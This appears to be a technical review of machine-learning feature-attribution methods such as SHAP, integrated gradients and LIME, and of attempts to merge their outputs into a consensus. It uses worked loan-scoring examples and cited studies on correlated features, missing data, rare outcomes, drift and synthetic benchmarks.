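The applicant earns 30, and the baseline is someone who earns 40. Income is the only feature, so completeness requires both SHAP and integrated gradients to give it an attribution of 25 − 20 = 5 in each model. If the applicant earned 32 instead, the risk would fall by 1 in model A and rise by 1 in model B. The two explainers agree, but an applicant who knows only the attributions can't tell whether a higher income would help.

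Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour near a case and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. A user who infers the behaviour from the attribution alone therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing across all the models in that class. The theorem requires that the models can bend as model B does, which neural networks can, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It does not apply if the models must be linear.

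The original theorem concerns what a user can infer from certain explainers, and its proof works even when those explainers give identical attributions. Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarise it as proof that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement unavoidable.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, so the researchers also tested neural networks on five public tables and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. They checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some tables but not others, and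 every method did badly on the images.

These results suggest that merging SHAP with other explainers could hide a useful answer. In the example above, the plain gradient is −0.5 for model A and +0.5 for model B, so the applicant can see from it what a small rise in income would do. Averaging it with two attributions of 5 gives a positive number for both models. The results do not mean that SHAP fails at its own task of dividing up the gap to a baseline.

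Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. The lender could enter an income of 32 and compare the two predictions. Checking many features and many changes takes more work. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features alters the output by more than 1%. This estimate assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change.

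*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The paper proposes attributions for groups of features instead of single features. Averaging ordinary attributions would not produce group attributions, because the average would still have a separate number for each feature.

### Models that agree on predictions

The same difficulty arises when a consensus combines several models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same predictions. The study used 24 public datasets and five types of model: three kinds of gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and logistic regression. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP values only for test cases that all five models put in the same class.

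Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. When one model was tree-based and the other logistic regression, 87.6% differed. On a table of incomes, XGBoost, a gradient-boosted model, consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model they examined, even for people who got the same prediction from both.

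The 76.8% figure may overstate the disagreement, because two models that share two of their top three features still count as differing. The models also had to agree only on the class, so one might have predicted a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the explainers, since the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP can use either of two value functions, which give different results for correlated features.

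Repeating the analysis with LIME on five datasets supports the view that agreement does not show correctness. With SHAP, the average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. With LIME, the gap between these averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different models look more alike, and acknowledges that the size of the gap may be partly specific to SHAP.

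In another test, XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on the same data produced explanations with an average correlation of only 0.37. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two runs probably produced the same model.

If both models' explanations are correct, it is not obvious what their average explains. Suppose XGBoost's SHAP values are 5 for marital status, 4 for age and 0 for education, and logistic regression's are 0, 4 and 5. The averages are 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so age ranks first in the average but not in either model.

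SHAP values are linear in the model, so if both models use the same baseline and output scale, these averages are the exact SHAP values of a third model that averages the two models' outputs. A lender that makes decisions with this combined model can use them, but they do not explain the decisions of XGBoost alone. This interpretation no longer holds when someone merges different explainers for different models, as Vascotto and colleagues did.

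The average could instead be used to estimate the rule behind the data. For this to work, the models' errors would need to differ, but all five models learn from the same table. If the table contains a column that leaks the target, they may all rely on it, and their agreement would make the column's importance look like a reliable finding.

Thackshanaramana proposes using the average rank correlation between models as a warning sign rather than merging their attributions. When the correlation among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs in 89.2% of cases, compared with 34.1% when the correlation was below 0.5. This helps a lender judge how much an explanation depends on the choice of model, but not whether it describes the lender's own model correctly.

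### Training a network so that explainers agree

Researchers can also increase agreement by changing the model itself. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, introduced a training method called PEAR, short for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. A neural network normally learns by minimising a loss, which measures its prediction errors. PEAR adds a penalty for disagreement between two explainers:

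loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement

When λ = 0, the explainers don't affect training, and higher values give their agreement more weight. The disagreement term combines the correlation between the attributions with the correlation between their ranks. The formula in the paper adds these correlations to the loss, which would reward disagreement, so the software presumably reverses their sign. Training requires a loss that changes smoothly, so the researchers replace exact ranks with a smooth approximation.

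They trained networks to make the plain gradient and integrated gradients agree, using three public tables with six or seven features each. On a table of California house prices, the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of a case.

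The networks became less accurate as λ increased. On a table about electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three tables. The researchers had set this as their minimum standard because a lender could otherwise use the simpler model.

PEAR seems to work partly by making networks more linear. If the slope hardly changes along the path that integrated gradients uses, the average slope is close to the plain gradient. But linearity is not enough, since agreement hardly improved when the researchers made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead. The loan model, for example, is perfectly linear, yet its plain gradient and integrated gradients have a rank correlation of 0, because only integrated gradients depends on how far each feature is from the baseline.

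Schwarzschild and colleagues defend agreement as a practical benefit, because it reduces how much the choice of explainer influences what people learn about a decision. A developer can also decide how much accuracy to give up for agreement, instead of discovering that explainers disagree after the model is in use. They do not claim that agreement in itself makes a model easier to understand. In a test with added random columns, they found no sign that the explanations had become uninformative, but they have not tested whether people make better judgements with the new networks.

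This is a reasonable defence for a lender that is still choosing a model. If two networks are almost equally accurate, the one whose explanations depend less on the choice of explainer is probably easier to work with. But higher agreement on the new network does not show which explainer was right about the old one. An auditor of the new network also can't treat agreement between its plain gradient and integrated gradients as independent confirmation, because the developer trained the network to produce that agreement.

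## How messy features change a consensus

Two explainers that measure different things can still give similar results on a clean table like those in the WISCA experiment. Their results are more likely to differ when the data has correlated columns, missing values, categorical features, rare outcomes, uneven scales or changes over time, and a consensus then has to merge the differing results.

### Correlated columns

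A lender's table might contain each applicant's debt twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from a credit bureau (x₂). A third column, x₃, holds missed payments. All three have an average of zero, x₂ always equals x₁, and x₃ is unrelated to both. The model ignores x₂:

risk score = x₁ + 0.8 × x₃

Suppose an applicant has a value of 1 in every column. Interventional SHAP calculates Shapley values as if the columns were independent, while conditional SHAP accounts for their correlation.

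If only x₂ is known, the expected score under interventional SHAP is still 0. Under conditional SHAP it is 1, because x₁ must also be 1. Since x₂ comes before x₁ in half of all orders, conditional SHAP gives x₂ half the credit for debt. The last column of the table shows the averages taken after WISCA's min–max scaling.

| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Plain mean | Mean after min–max scaling |
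|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (debt) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x₂ (copy of debt) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₃ (missed payments) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The plain mean ranks missed payments first, although debt contributes more to the score, and it gives credit to x₂, a column the model never uses. Scaling removes the credit for x₂ but pushes debt further down, because debt's value of 0.5 is the lowest in the conditional column and is scaled to 0.

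If the lender retrains the model and gets 0.5 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂ + 0.8 × x₃, each applicant's prediction stays the same because the two debt columns never differ. Interventional SHAP changes to (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), while conditional SHAP stays the same, so it cannot distinguish the two models. Permutation importance also changes. If each column has a variance of 1 and the model's errors are unrelated to the columns, shuffling x₁ adds 2 to the squared error of the first model but only 0.5 to that of the second. Shuffling x₃ adds 1.28 in both cases. Debt therefore drops from first place to second, unless the lender shuffles both debt columns together.

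Researchers disagree about which kind of SHAP is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, recommend interventional SHAP because conditional SHAP can credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey summarise other researchers' objection that interventional SHAP runs the model on cases that never occur, such as an applicant whose two debt figures differ. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that crediting an unused feature can be useful. If a model excludes ethnicity but uses postcode as a substitute, conditional SHAP may reveal this.

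Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four features of 25,535 people in a US health survey. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference.

In a test on peer-to-peer loans, each applicant's highest-ranked features were set to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional SHAP. The test was bound to favour this method, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in the model's output from setting that feature to its average.

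Conditional SHAP did better in a test on gene data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response using 40 of those genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the lasso had skipped.

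A lender explaining a rejection and a biologist looking for genes therefore need different kinds of SHAP. Averaging the two gives the lender a less accurate account of its model and the biologist a less complete list of candidate genes.

### Finding regions where explanations agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to dependence between features, as in the debt example, and to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. They illustrate both with this model:

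output = 3 × x₁ × x₂ + x₃ + 2 × x₄

Here x₁ varies around 0, and x₂ and x₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of x₄ equals x₃, so x₃ and x₄ are correlated.

When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the interaction adds 3 to the output. An explainer that evaluates x₁ alone assigns x₁ 0 of this, because the positive and negative values of x₂ cancel out. An explainer that removes x₁ and keeps everything else assigns x₁ all 3. Interventional SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, so x₁ gets 1.5.

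The correlation causes a separate disagreement about x₄. If x₄ is 1, its own term contributes 2, but an explainer that conditions on x₄ alone gives it about 2.76, because a high x₄ also makes x₃ likely to be 1.

GRANITE divides the cases into regions in which the explainers agree, rather than averaging their answers. Among cases where x₂ is 1, the interaction is 3 × x₁, and all three explainers give x₁ an attribution of 3. They give x₂ an attribution of 0 because it doesn't vary within that region, so its influence appears only in the region's definition. Splitting on x₃ removes the other disagreement in the same way.

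The method finds the regions by building a small decision tree. It tries up to 40 ways of splitting the cases on each feature, recalculates both explanations in the two resulting groups, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It repeats this within each group, then undoes splits that reduced disagreement only slightly. The calculation needs the model's prediction for every pairing of two cases, which means a million predictions per feature for 1,000 cases.

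The researchers tested the method on the bike-rental table, using ten features of time and weather. They compared ordinary permutation importance with a conditional version that accounts for correlations. With up to three successive splits, which give at most eight regions, 2% to 5% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model. For two kinds of curve that show how predictions change with a feature, 11% to 16% remained.

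The regions themselves can also be informative. One split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. A single explanation for the whole table would blend the two patterns.

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If the effect of income changed gradually with age, the lender might need too many regions for the result to be readable. The method also compares only explanations of the same kind, such as two local ones or two based on prediction error. WISCA merges explanations of different kinds, so its explainers could still disagree within a single region.

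### Missing values

Most explainers need a number in every cell, so someone has to fill in missing values first. Suppose the loan applicant from the first example left the debt field blank and the lender entered the average, 10. The SHAP value for debt is now 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 5, all of it from the debt figure the lender filled in, and the plain gradient is still 0.5. The arithmetic mean for debt drops from 8.5 to 1.83, and missed payments, at 5.33, become the most important feature.

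Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove the SHAP part of this result for a linear model with one feature in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*. The same effect changes global importance, usually measured as the average size of a feature's SHAP values. If 40% of the values are missing at random and the model's slope stays the same, 40% of the cases contribute nothing, and the feature's importance drops to about 60% of its correct value. If every column has the same share of gaps, the ranking of features may stay the same. In a lender's table, though, income might have many gaps and missed payments none, so income would lose importance relative to missed payments.

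Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, took data on 1,599 red wines, deleted 40% of the values at random, and filled the gaps with averages. The features still ranked in a similar order of importance, but the importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor of quality, was far too low. The model's squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, so the problem would be hard to detect from accuracy.

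More elaborate methods predict each missing value from the other columns. Vo and colleagues compared six ways of filling gaps on a table of California house prices, after deleting between 20% and 80% of the values. The method with the lowest prediction error never had the lowest error in its SHAP values. With 20% missing, a random-forest method had the lowest prediction error (0.174) and a SHAP error of 0.061. A method based on normal distributions had a higher prediction error (0.239) but a lower SHAP error (0.054).

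The researchers also tested XGBoost, which accepts gaps and sends them down a chosen branch of each tree. Its SHAP error was about 0.35, but some of that comes from the type of model rather than the gaps, because the reference was a linear regression on the complete table. Still, gaps in median income received attributions of up to about 1.6, which is odd because the researchers had chosen the gaps at random, so they contained no information about prices.

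A consensus doesn't solve these problems, because all its explainers receive the same filled-in table. If the lender guessed an applicant's income wrongly, every explainer uses the wrong income, so their agreement isn't evidence that the guess was accurate.

Multiple imputation addresses this problem by filling the gaps in the table several times with different plausible values. The user explains a model for each completed table and averages the results. This average is easier to defend than one across explainers because every attribution estimates the same quantity. In simulations by Golchian and Wright, filling the gaps only once usually made the confidence intervals around SHAP and permutation importance too narrow. Intervals from multiple imputation were mostly much closer to the intended 95% coverage.

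The alternative is to leave missing values unfilled. *AICO* (2025), which presents a significance test for features, recommends excluding a case only from tests of the features it lacks. Data from several hospitals often lack whole blocks of columns because one hospital never recorded them. For such data, *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports that filling the gaps first produced squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that don't fill them.

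### When the gap itself carries information

People may leave a field blank for a reason connected to the outcome. In *Risk Factors for Cervical Cancer (Classification)*, Molnar concedes that replacing missing answers with the most common one is "probably a bad solution". The questions are very private, so the women who skipped them may differ from those who answered.

Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, predict dementia from 38 features in UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. Of these features, 37 have missing values, and all 37 were missing more often among people who later developed dementia. For 33 of them, the link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. Dementia occurred in 1.76% of people with no missing values and 3.61% of those with three or four.

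A model can learn such a pattern even after someone fills the gaps. Suppose 20% of applicants leave income blank, the lender enters the average of 40, and these applicants default more often. A flexible model can learn to add 6 points to the risk score when income is exactly 40. SHAP then attributes 6 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8 points to income for these applicants, which makes earning 40 look risky.

Adding a missing-value indicator, a column that is 1 when the field was blank and 0 otherwise, makes the explanation clearer. If the model adds its 6 points through this column, the indicator gets the 4.8 and income gets 0. The loan officer can see that the blank field raised the score and ask the applicant for the figure.

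Adding an indicator for missing income divides income's influence between two columns, so each may rank lower than a single column would. Permutation importance shuffles the two columns separately, which creates applicants whose income is both marked as missing and recorded as 75.

Kavaklı and Tek wanted their model to ignore missing values, because the pattern of gaps might be specific to how UK Biobank collected its data. They filled each gap with a value drawn at random from other participants. This removed an advantage. An older dementia model had an average precision of 0.127 when it could use the gaps and 0.118 when it could not. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the few people who develop a condition above everyone else. *AICO*, by contrast, suggests that a feature's importance with its gaps included may be more relevant if the same gaps will occur when the model is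 in use.

The random values used to fill in the table affected which features seemed to matter. Kavaklı and Tek repeated their selection ten times with different random values and got between 40 and 59 features each time. Only 29 appeared in all ten runs. They kept the 38 that appeared in at least eight, so their consensus was across filled-in tables rather than across explainers.

One of their results suggests that gaps don't always change an explanation much. When they retrained the final model and let it use the gaps, SHAP put the same features at the top and bottom of the ranking. However, all 38 features had already proved useful when the gaps were filled randomly, so any column that mattered mainly because of its gaps had probably dropped out.

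### Categories with many values

Many models cannot take a category such as the purpose of a loan as input, so developers use one-hot encoding, which turns the category into one yes-or-no column for each value. In the UK Biobank study, expanding the multiple-choice questions this way increased the table from 11,340 columns to 37,693.

Suppose there are four equally common loan purposes. Starting a business adds 6 points to the risk score, consolidating debts adds 2, buying a car subtracts 2, and repairing a home subtracts 6. Treated as a single feature, purpose has an average absolute SHAP value of 4. The average for missed payments is 3, so purpose ranks first.

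After one-hot encoding, the business column has a SHAP value of 6 × (1 − 0.25) = 4.5 for applicants who want a business loan and 6 × (0 − 0.25) = −1.5 for everyone else. Its average absolute SHAP value is 2.25. The home-repairs column also gets 2.25, and the other two get 0.75 each. Missed payments now rank first, although the model makes the same predictions as before.

The lender can repair this before merging the explanations by adding the signed SHAP values for each applicant and then taking absolute values. For an applicant who wants a business loan, the four purpose columns have values of 4.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the original 6. Doing this for every applicant restores the correct importance of 4. The lender can't do this once a consensus function has turned the attributions into ranks or votes. With top-5 voting, the purpose columns could also take up four of the five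 places.

Permutation importance needs a different fix, which is to shuffle all four purpose columns together. Shuffling only the business column creates applicants with two purposes or none. Herbinger and colleagues also allow for groups of features in GRANITE, so the lender could treat purpose as one feature when looking for regions.

Impurity-based importance has the opposite bias when a column has many distinct values. A decision tree can split a yes-or-no column only once along any branch, but it can split a column of record numbers repeatedly. Suppose four of eight applicants defaulted, and a yes-or-no column puts two defaulters and two non-defaulters on each side. Splitting on that column doesn't reduce impurity. With enough splits on the record number, the tree can put every applicant in a separate branch and remove all the impurity, even if the numbers are random.

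The same information can rank too high or too low depending on how it is coded. If postcode is stored as one number, a tree can split it in many places. If it is stored as hundreds of yes-or-no columns, each column allows only one split, and the credit is divided among them.

A consensus provides some protection against this bias. If impurity-based importance gives a column of record numbers the highest scaled score of 1 and five other explainers give it 0, its average is only 0.17, though it would still rank above any feature with a lower average. The experiment by Banegas-Luna and colleagues could not reveal this bias because all their columns contained random decimal numbers and allowed a similar number of tree splits.

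### Rare outcomes

When few applicants default, most of the predictions that go into a global explanation are for people who repay. WISCA's certainty weight, 1 − 4p(1 − p), makes this imbalance worse. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants have a predicted default risk of 0.05 and the other 50 have one of 0.5. Each of the 950 gets a weight of 0.81 and each of the 50 gets a weight of 0, so the uncertain applicants have no influence on the explanation. A plain average would give them 5% of the influence.

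This can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. Suppose the 50 applicants are those with a recent bankruptcy, and the model uses nothing else. The average risk is 0.0725, so bankruptcy has a SHAP value of 0.5 − 0.0725 = 0.4275 for these applicants and −0.0225 for the rest. The plain average of these values is 0. The certainty weight gives the 50 applicants zero weight, so the weighted average, leaving out WISCA's scaling, is 0.95 × 0.81 × (−0.0225), or about −0.017. This makes bankruptcy appear to lower the risk.

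In the dementia data, the average predicted risk is 2.27%, which would give a weight of 0.91. Someone with a risk of 20%, almost nine times the average, would get a weight of 0.36.

Permutation importance can be 0 for every feature. If the lender predicts a default only when the risk exceeds 0.5, its model predicts repayment for all 1,000 applicants. Shuffling any column, including bankruptcy, cannot change these predictions, so the accuracy stays the same.

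Measuring the drop in average precision instead avoids this problem. In the UK Biobank study, a model with no information would have an average precision of 0.023, a model using only age reached 0.076, and the full model reached about 0.14. The lender could also merge explanations separately for high-risk and low-risk applicants.

Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested one fairly rare outcome, though probably not on purpose. The printed rule for their fifth table puts only about 5% of rows in the smaller of the two possible classes. Voting found the whole rule, and WISCA came close. This is only mildly reassuring because the same four features decide both classes, so an explanation based almost entirely on the majority class could still find them. A table with a feature that matters only for the rare class would be a harder test.

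### Columns on different scales

A column's scale can change the model, the explanation or both. In nearest-neighbour models and many others, a column with large numbers counts for more, as seemed to happen with the patient numbers and the proline values. Scale also affects regressions that penalise large weights to avoid overfitting. If debt is measured in thousands of euros and has a weight of 0.5, the squared weight is 0.25. If debt is measured in euros, the equivalent weight is 0.0005, and its square is a million times smaller. The penalty then barely limits the weight on debt, so the model may rely on debt more.

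SHAP and permutation importance measure changes in the model's output or error, so they should describe whatever model training produces. Their agreement on debt would correctly describe the model but would be misleading as a finding about borrowers. Unlike them, the plain gradient depends on the unit a feature is measured in, even when the model's predictions stay the same.

The lender can separate the two effects by changing the unit of one column and retraining the model. If the predictions stay the same but the consensus changes, the explainers or the consensus function is at fault. If the predictions change too, as they did in scikit-learn's demonstration with the wine table, the model is sensitive to scale.

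### Changes over time

Explanations can change even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the average income rises from 40 to 45 and the lender updates the reference data for SHAP. For an applicant who earns 30, income's SHAP value rises from 2 to 3. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline still gives −6 and the plain gradient is still −0.2, so the arithmetic mean of the three moves from −1.40 to −1.07.

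A change in a column's meaning can make the explanation methods disagree. Suppose the lender starts counting a payment as missed after one day instead of thirty, and the column stops predicting defaults. SHAP still gives the column a high attribution, because the old model uses it. Permutation importance on new records falls towards 0, because shuffling the column no longer makes the predictions worse. Impurity-based importance doesn't change, because it was calculated from the training data. A consensus of the three mixes information from different periods and hides the disagreement that could have alerted the lender to the change.

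Such changes also affect WISCA's regression weight. If the typical error grows from 1 to 3 units, the weight of the local explanations falls from 0.61 to 0.22. Global explainers, including any that still describe the old data, then have more influence.

The bike-rental table gives some evidence that feature importance varies over time. Herbinger and colleagues found that on working days, features made less difference to the model's error in 2011 than in 2012. However, their model had data from both years and used the year as a feature, so the result does not show what happens when a model trained on 2011 data is used to explain 2012 rentals, which is closer to the lender's situation.

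### Which faults an invented table can reproduce

A researcher can add a simple version of each of these faults to synthetic data and still know the rule. It is harder to make the faults resemble those in an organisation's records.

| Fault | How to add it | What is hard to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Copy a column or draw columns from a joint distribution | Dependencies that involve many columns or only some cases |
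| Missing values | Delete values at random or according to a rule | The real reasons why people leave fields blank |
| Categories | Add columns with many values and one-hot encode them | Rare, overlapping or inconsistently used codes |
| Rare outcomes | Change the threshold so that few cases qualify | Rare cases that have different causes |
| Scale | Multiply a column by a constant | Units that vary within one column |
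| Change over time | Change the rule or the averages halfway through | Changes that nobody has documented |

Golchian and Wright simulated missing data by deleting values completely at random, based on other columns, or based on the value itself, as happens when applicants with large debts leave the debt field blank. They could compare every result with the complete data, which Kavaklı and Tek could not do for UK Biobank. But they had to choose the rule for deleting values, and nobody knows the corresponding rule for a real questionnaire.

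Another option is to train a generative model on a real table and use it to generate new rows, which should contain many of the original's faults. To check the generated rows, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, train a classifier to tell them from real ones, then use explainers to find out which features the classifier relies on. If it relies on the combination of age and income, for instance, the generator has probably failed to reproduce how the two are related.

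This check can have the same problems as any other explanation. Kapar and colleagues warn that permutation importance can be inaccurate for highly correlated features, because shuffling creates unrealistic rows. They suggest shuffling in a way that preserves the correlations, which requires a good model of how the features depend on each other.

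## Whether results carry over to real data

A direct test would score the same consensus functions on a synthetic table and on an organisation's own records, and check whether the same function came first on both. Banegas-Luna and colleagues scored consensus functions only on synthetic data. Other researchers have studied related questions, such as whether the explainer that does best on synthetic data also does best on real data. Some measured agreement between explainers, while others measured recovery of a known rule or the effect of removing features.

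### Agreement on network traffic

A network intrusion detection system looks for attacks among the connections to a network, and security staff who receive an alert need to know what caused it. Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) examined in *Agree to Disagree* whether different explainers would produce the same explanation. They use "consensus" to mean agreement between explainers and did not merge any attributions.

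They trained five types of model on three public datasets and applied six explainers, including SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Some explainers work only with trees or only with neural networks, which left 18 combinations of model and explainer. Each model used ten features. The lowest F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare classes, was 0.96 out of 1, so any disagreement is unlikely to come from poor models.

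The researchers compared every result with chance. Two random lists of five features drawn from the same ten share 2.5 features on average. A stricter measure counts how many features match from the top down before the first mismatch. By chance, the top feature matches with probability 1/10, the top two with probability 1/90 and the top three with probability 1/720. The sum of these and the probabilities for the top four and top five is the expected number of matches, 0.113.

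On CIDDS-01, which has 8.5 million connection records, methods that alter the input mostly agreed with each other, as did gradient-based methods. Between the two groups, even the signs of the attributions often matched less than chance would predict. On CICIDS2017, which describes about 700,000 connections in more detail, similar models tended to have similar explanations. Agreement was highest on Edge-IIoTset, which contains traffic from internet-connected devices. On the stricter measure, many combinations did not agree on the top feature, and many did worse than random lists.

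The pattern of agreement therefore did not carry over from one real dataset to the next. AGREE, which gives more weight to explainers that agree with the others, would probably favour different explainers on each dataset. Some of the disagreement was harmless. On CICIDS2017, some explanations ranked average packet size first and others ranked maximum packet size first. A security analyst might draw the same conclusion from both.

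The explainers' high agreement on Edge-IIoTset is less reassuring because it may be due to target leakage. All five models, including a single-layer neural network, had an F1 score of 1.0000, and most of the top features concerned MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. Perfect scores on 2.2 million records suggest that a few columns may be nearly enough to predict the label, perhaps because of how the attacks were recorded.

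All three datasets are public benchmarks rather than operational data. Dietz and colleagues name tests on "real-world/more realistic traffic" as future work.

### Selecting features before training

Correlated features may cause some of this disagreement. A follow-up study, *I Choose You* (Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025), tested whether removing features before training would make SHAP and LIME agree more. It compared six methods of choosing ten features against random selection and against keeping every feature. It measured agreement as the overlap between the two explainers' top five features, counting a feature only if both gave it the same sign.

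The researchers began with synthetic tables of 1,000 rows. Each had five informative columns and between 10 and 50 extra columns of a single type. They generated 250 tables for every combination of extra-column type and number, and trained a random forest on each table.

| Extra columns | Effect of feature selection on agreement |
|---|---|
| More informative columns | Agreement stayed almost constant with selection and fell without it |
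| Exact copies | Choosing one column from each correlated group helped most |
| Combinations of other columns | Choosing from correlated groups still helped, but much less |
| Random noise | Choosing from correlated groups did clearly worse than other selection methods |

If the extra columns are copies, the table contains exactly five correlated groups, and choosing one column from each removes all the duplicates. Noise columns each form their own group, so the method may choose several useless ones. Another method, SelectKBest, rates each column separately, so it can choose the strongest column along with its copies, which leaves SHAP and LIME to rank identical columns. On tables with copies, SelectKBest led to less agreement than keeping every column.

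Agreement between explainers can be misleading. When the extra columns were informative, random selection led to the highest agreement on the order of the features, but the model became much less accurate. The researchers suspect that random selection often left only one strong feature, which both explainers ranked first. A lender could likewise make its explainers agree by deleting most of its useful columns.

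Results on the intrusion datasets differed from those on the synthetic tables. On CICIDS2017, reducing about 70 features to ten raised agreement only slightly in most cases. For the neural network, selection by impurity-based importance raised agreement most, but the F1 score fell by roughly 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, agreement was already high, and some selection methods lowered it. Only SelectKBest and impurity-based selection raised it, and a developer who relied on the synthetic results would have avoided both because they had performed worst with copied columns.

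This doesn't necessarily mean that synthetic data is a poor guide. Each synthetic table had only one type of extra column, whereas real traffic mixes copies, noise and partly related measurements, and Dietz and colleagues suggest that the effects of these columns cancel out. Synthetic tables that contain all four types at once could test this. The models for the intrusion data were also trained on 500,000 records, while those for the synthetic tables were trained on only 800 rows. Either difference could have changed which selection method did best.

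Removing correlated features can also discard information. In a small example from the same study, the target is the sum of two highly correlated features. A linear regression with both features had a squared error of 0.00. With only one of them, the error was 0.53 or 69.8, depending on which feature remained.

### AGOP-IxG on synthetic and public tables

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, asked a different question: does the explainer that best recovers a known rule also do best on real data? He works at the credit company Credit Karma and compared his own explainer, AGOP-IxG, with four others. It starts from a simple attribution for each feature:

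attribution = (value − average value) × slope of the model's output

AGOP-IxG filters the slopes before multiplying. It uses the training data to find which combinations of features usually change the model's output, and removes the part of each slope that belongs to rare or weak combinations. It then takes absolute values and scales them to add up to 1. In a linear model the slopes never vary, so the filter has no effect. For the loan applicant from the first example, debt would get 10/19, or 0.53, the same as its share of the SHAP total.

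Katakam built three synthetic tasks with 5,000 rows and 20 columns, of which five or six mattered. In the hardest, every row gets three scores:

score 1 = x₀ × x₁ + x₂

score 2 = x₃ × x₄ + x₅

score 3 = x₀ × x₃ + x₁ × x₄

The correct class is the one with the highest score after adding random noise. Katakam calculated the correct attributions from the slopes of these formulas and measured their rank correlation with each explainer's attributions.

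For real data, he used two public tables, Adult (incomes) and Credit Default (credit card customers). Neither has a known rule, so he replaced each explainer's top features with their averages, retrained the neural network and recorded its accuracy. A lower score means accuracy fell faster, which suggests a better ranking. The table shows averages over four runs. "Gradient × input" is the simple attribution without the filter.

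| Explainer | Linear task (higher is better) | Sparse task (higher is better) | Interaction task (higher is better) | Adult (lower is better) | Credit Default (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
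| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

AGOP-IxG had the highest correlation on all three synthetic tasks, but on real data it came last on Adult and third on Credit Default. LIME was by far the worst on the interaction task and the best on Credit Default. Katakam concludes that no method dominates on real data and that all five find similarly important features. The differences are small, but AGOP-IxG's last place on Adult is probably not chance, because it trails the best explainer by about four times the larger of their standard deviations.

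Katakam changed the measure along with the data, so the comparison does not show that synthetic results fail to carry over. The second measure also left little room for differences. Each score is the area under a curve of accuracy as the share of features removed rises from 0% to 50%, so doubling the score gives the average accuracy. On Adult, the averages range from 78.8% to 80.1%. If removing features had no effect, accuracy would stay at 81.5% (a score of 0.4075). About three quarters of the people in the table have the lower income, so a network that had lost all useful information could still be about 75% accurate (a score of roughly 0.377). The five explainers therefore differ by about a fifth of the plausible range.

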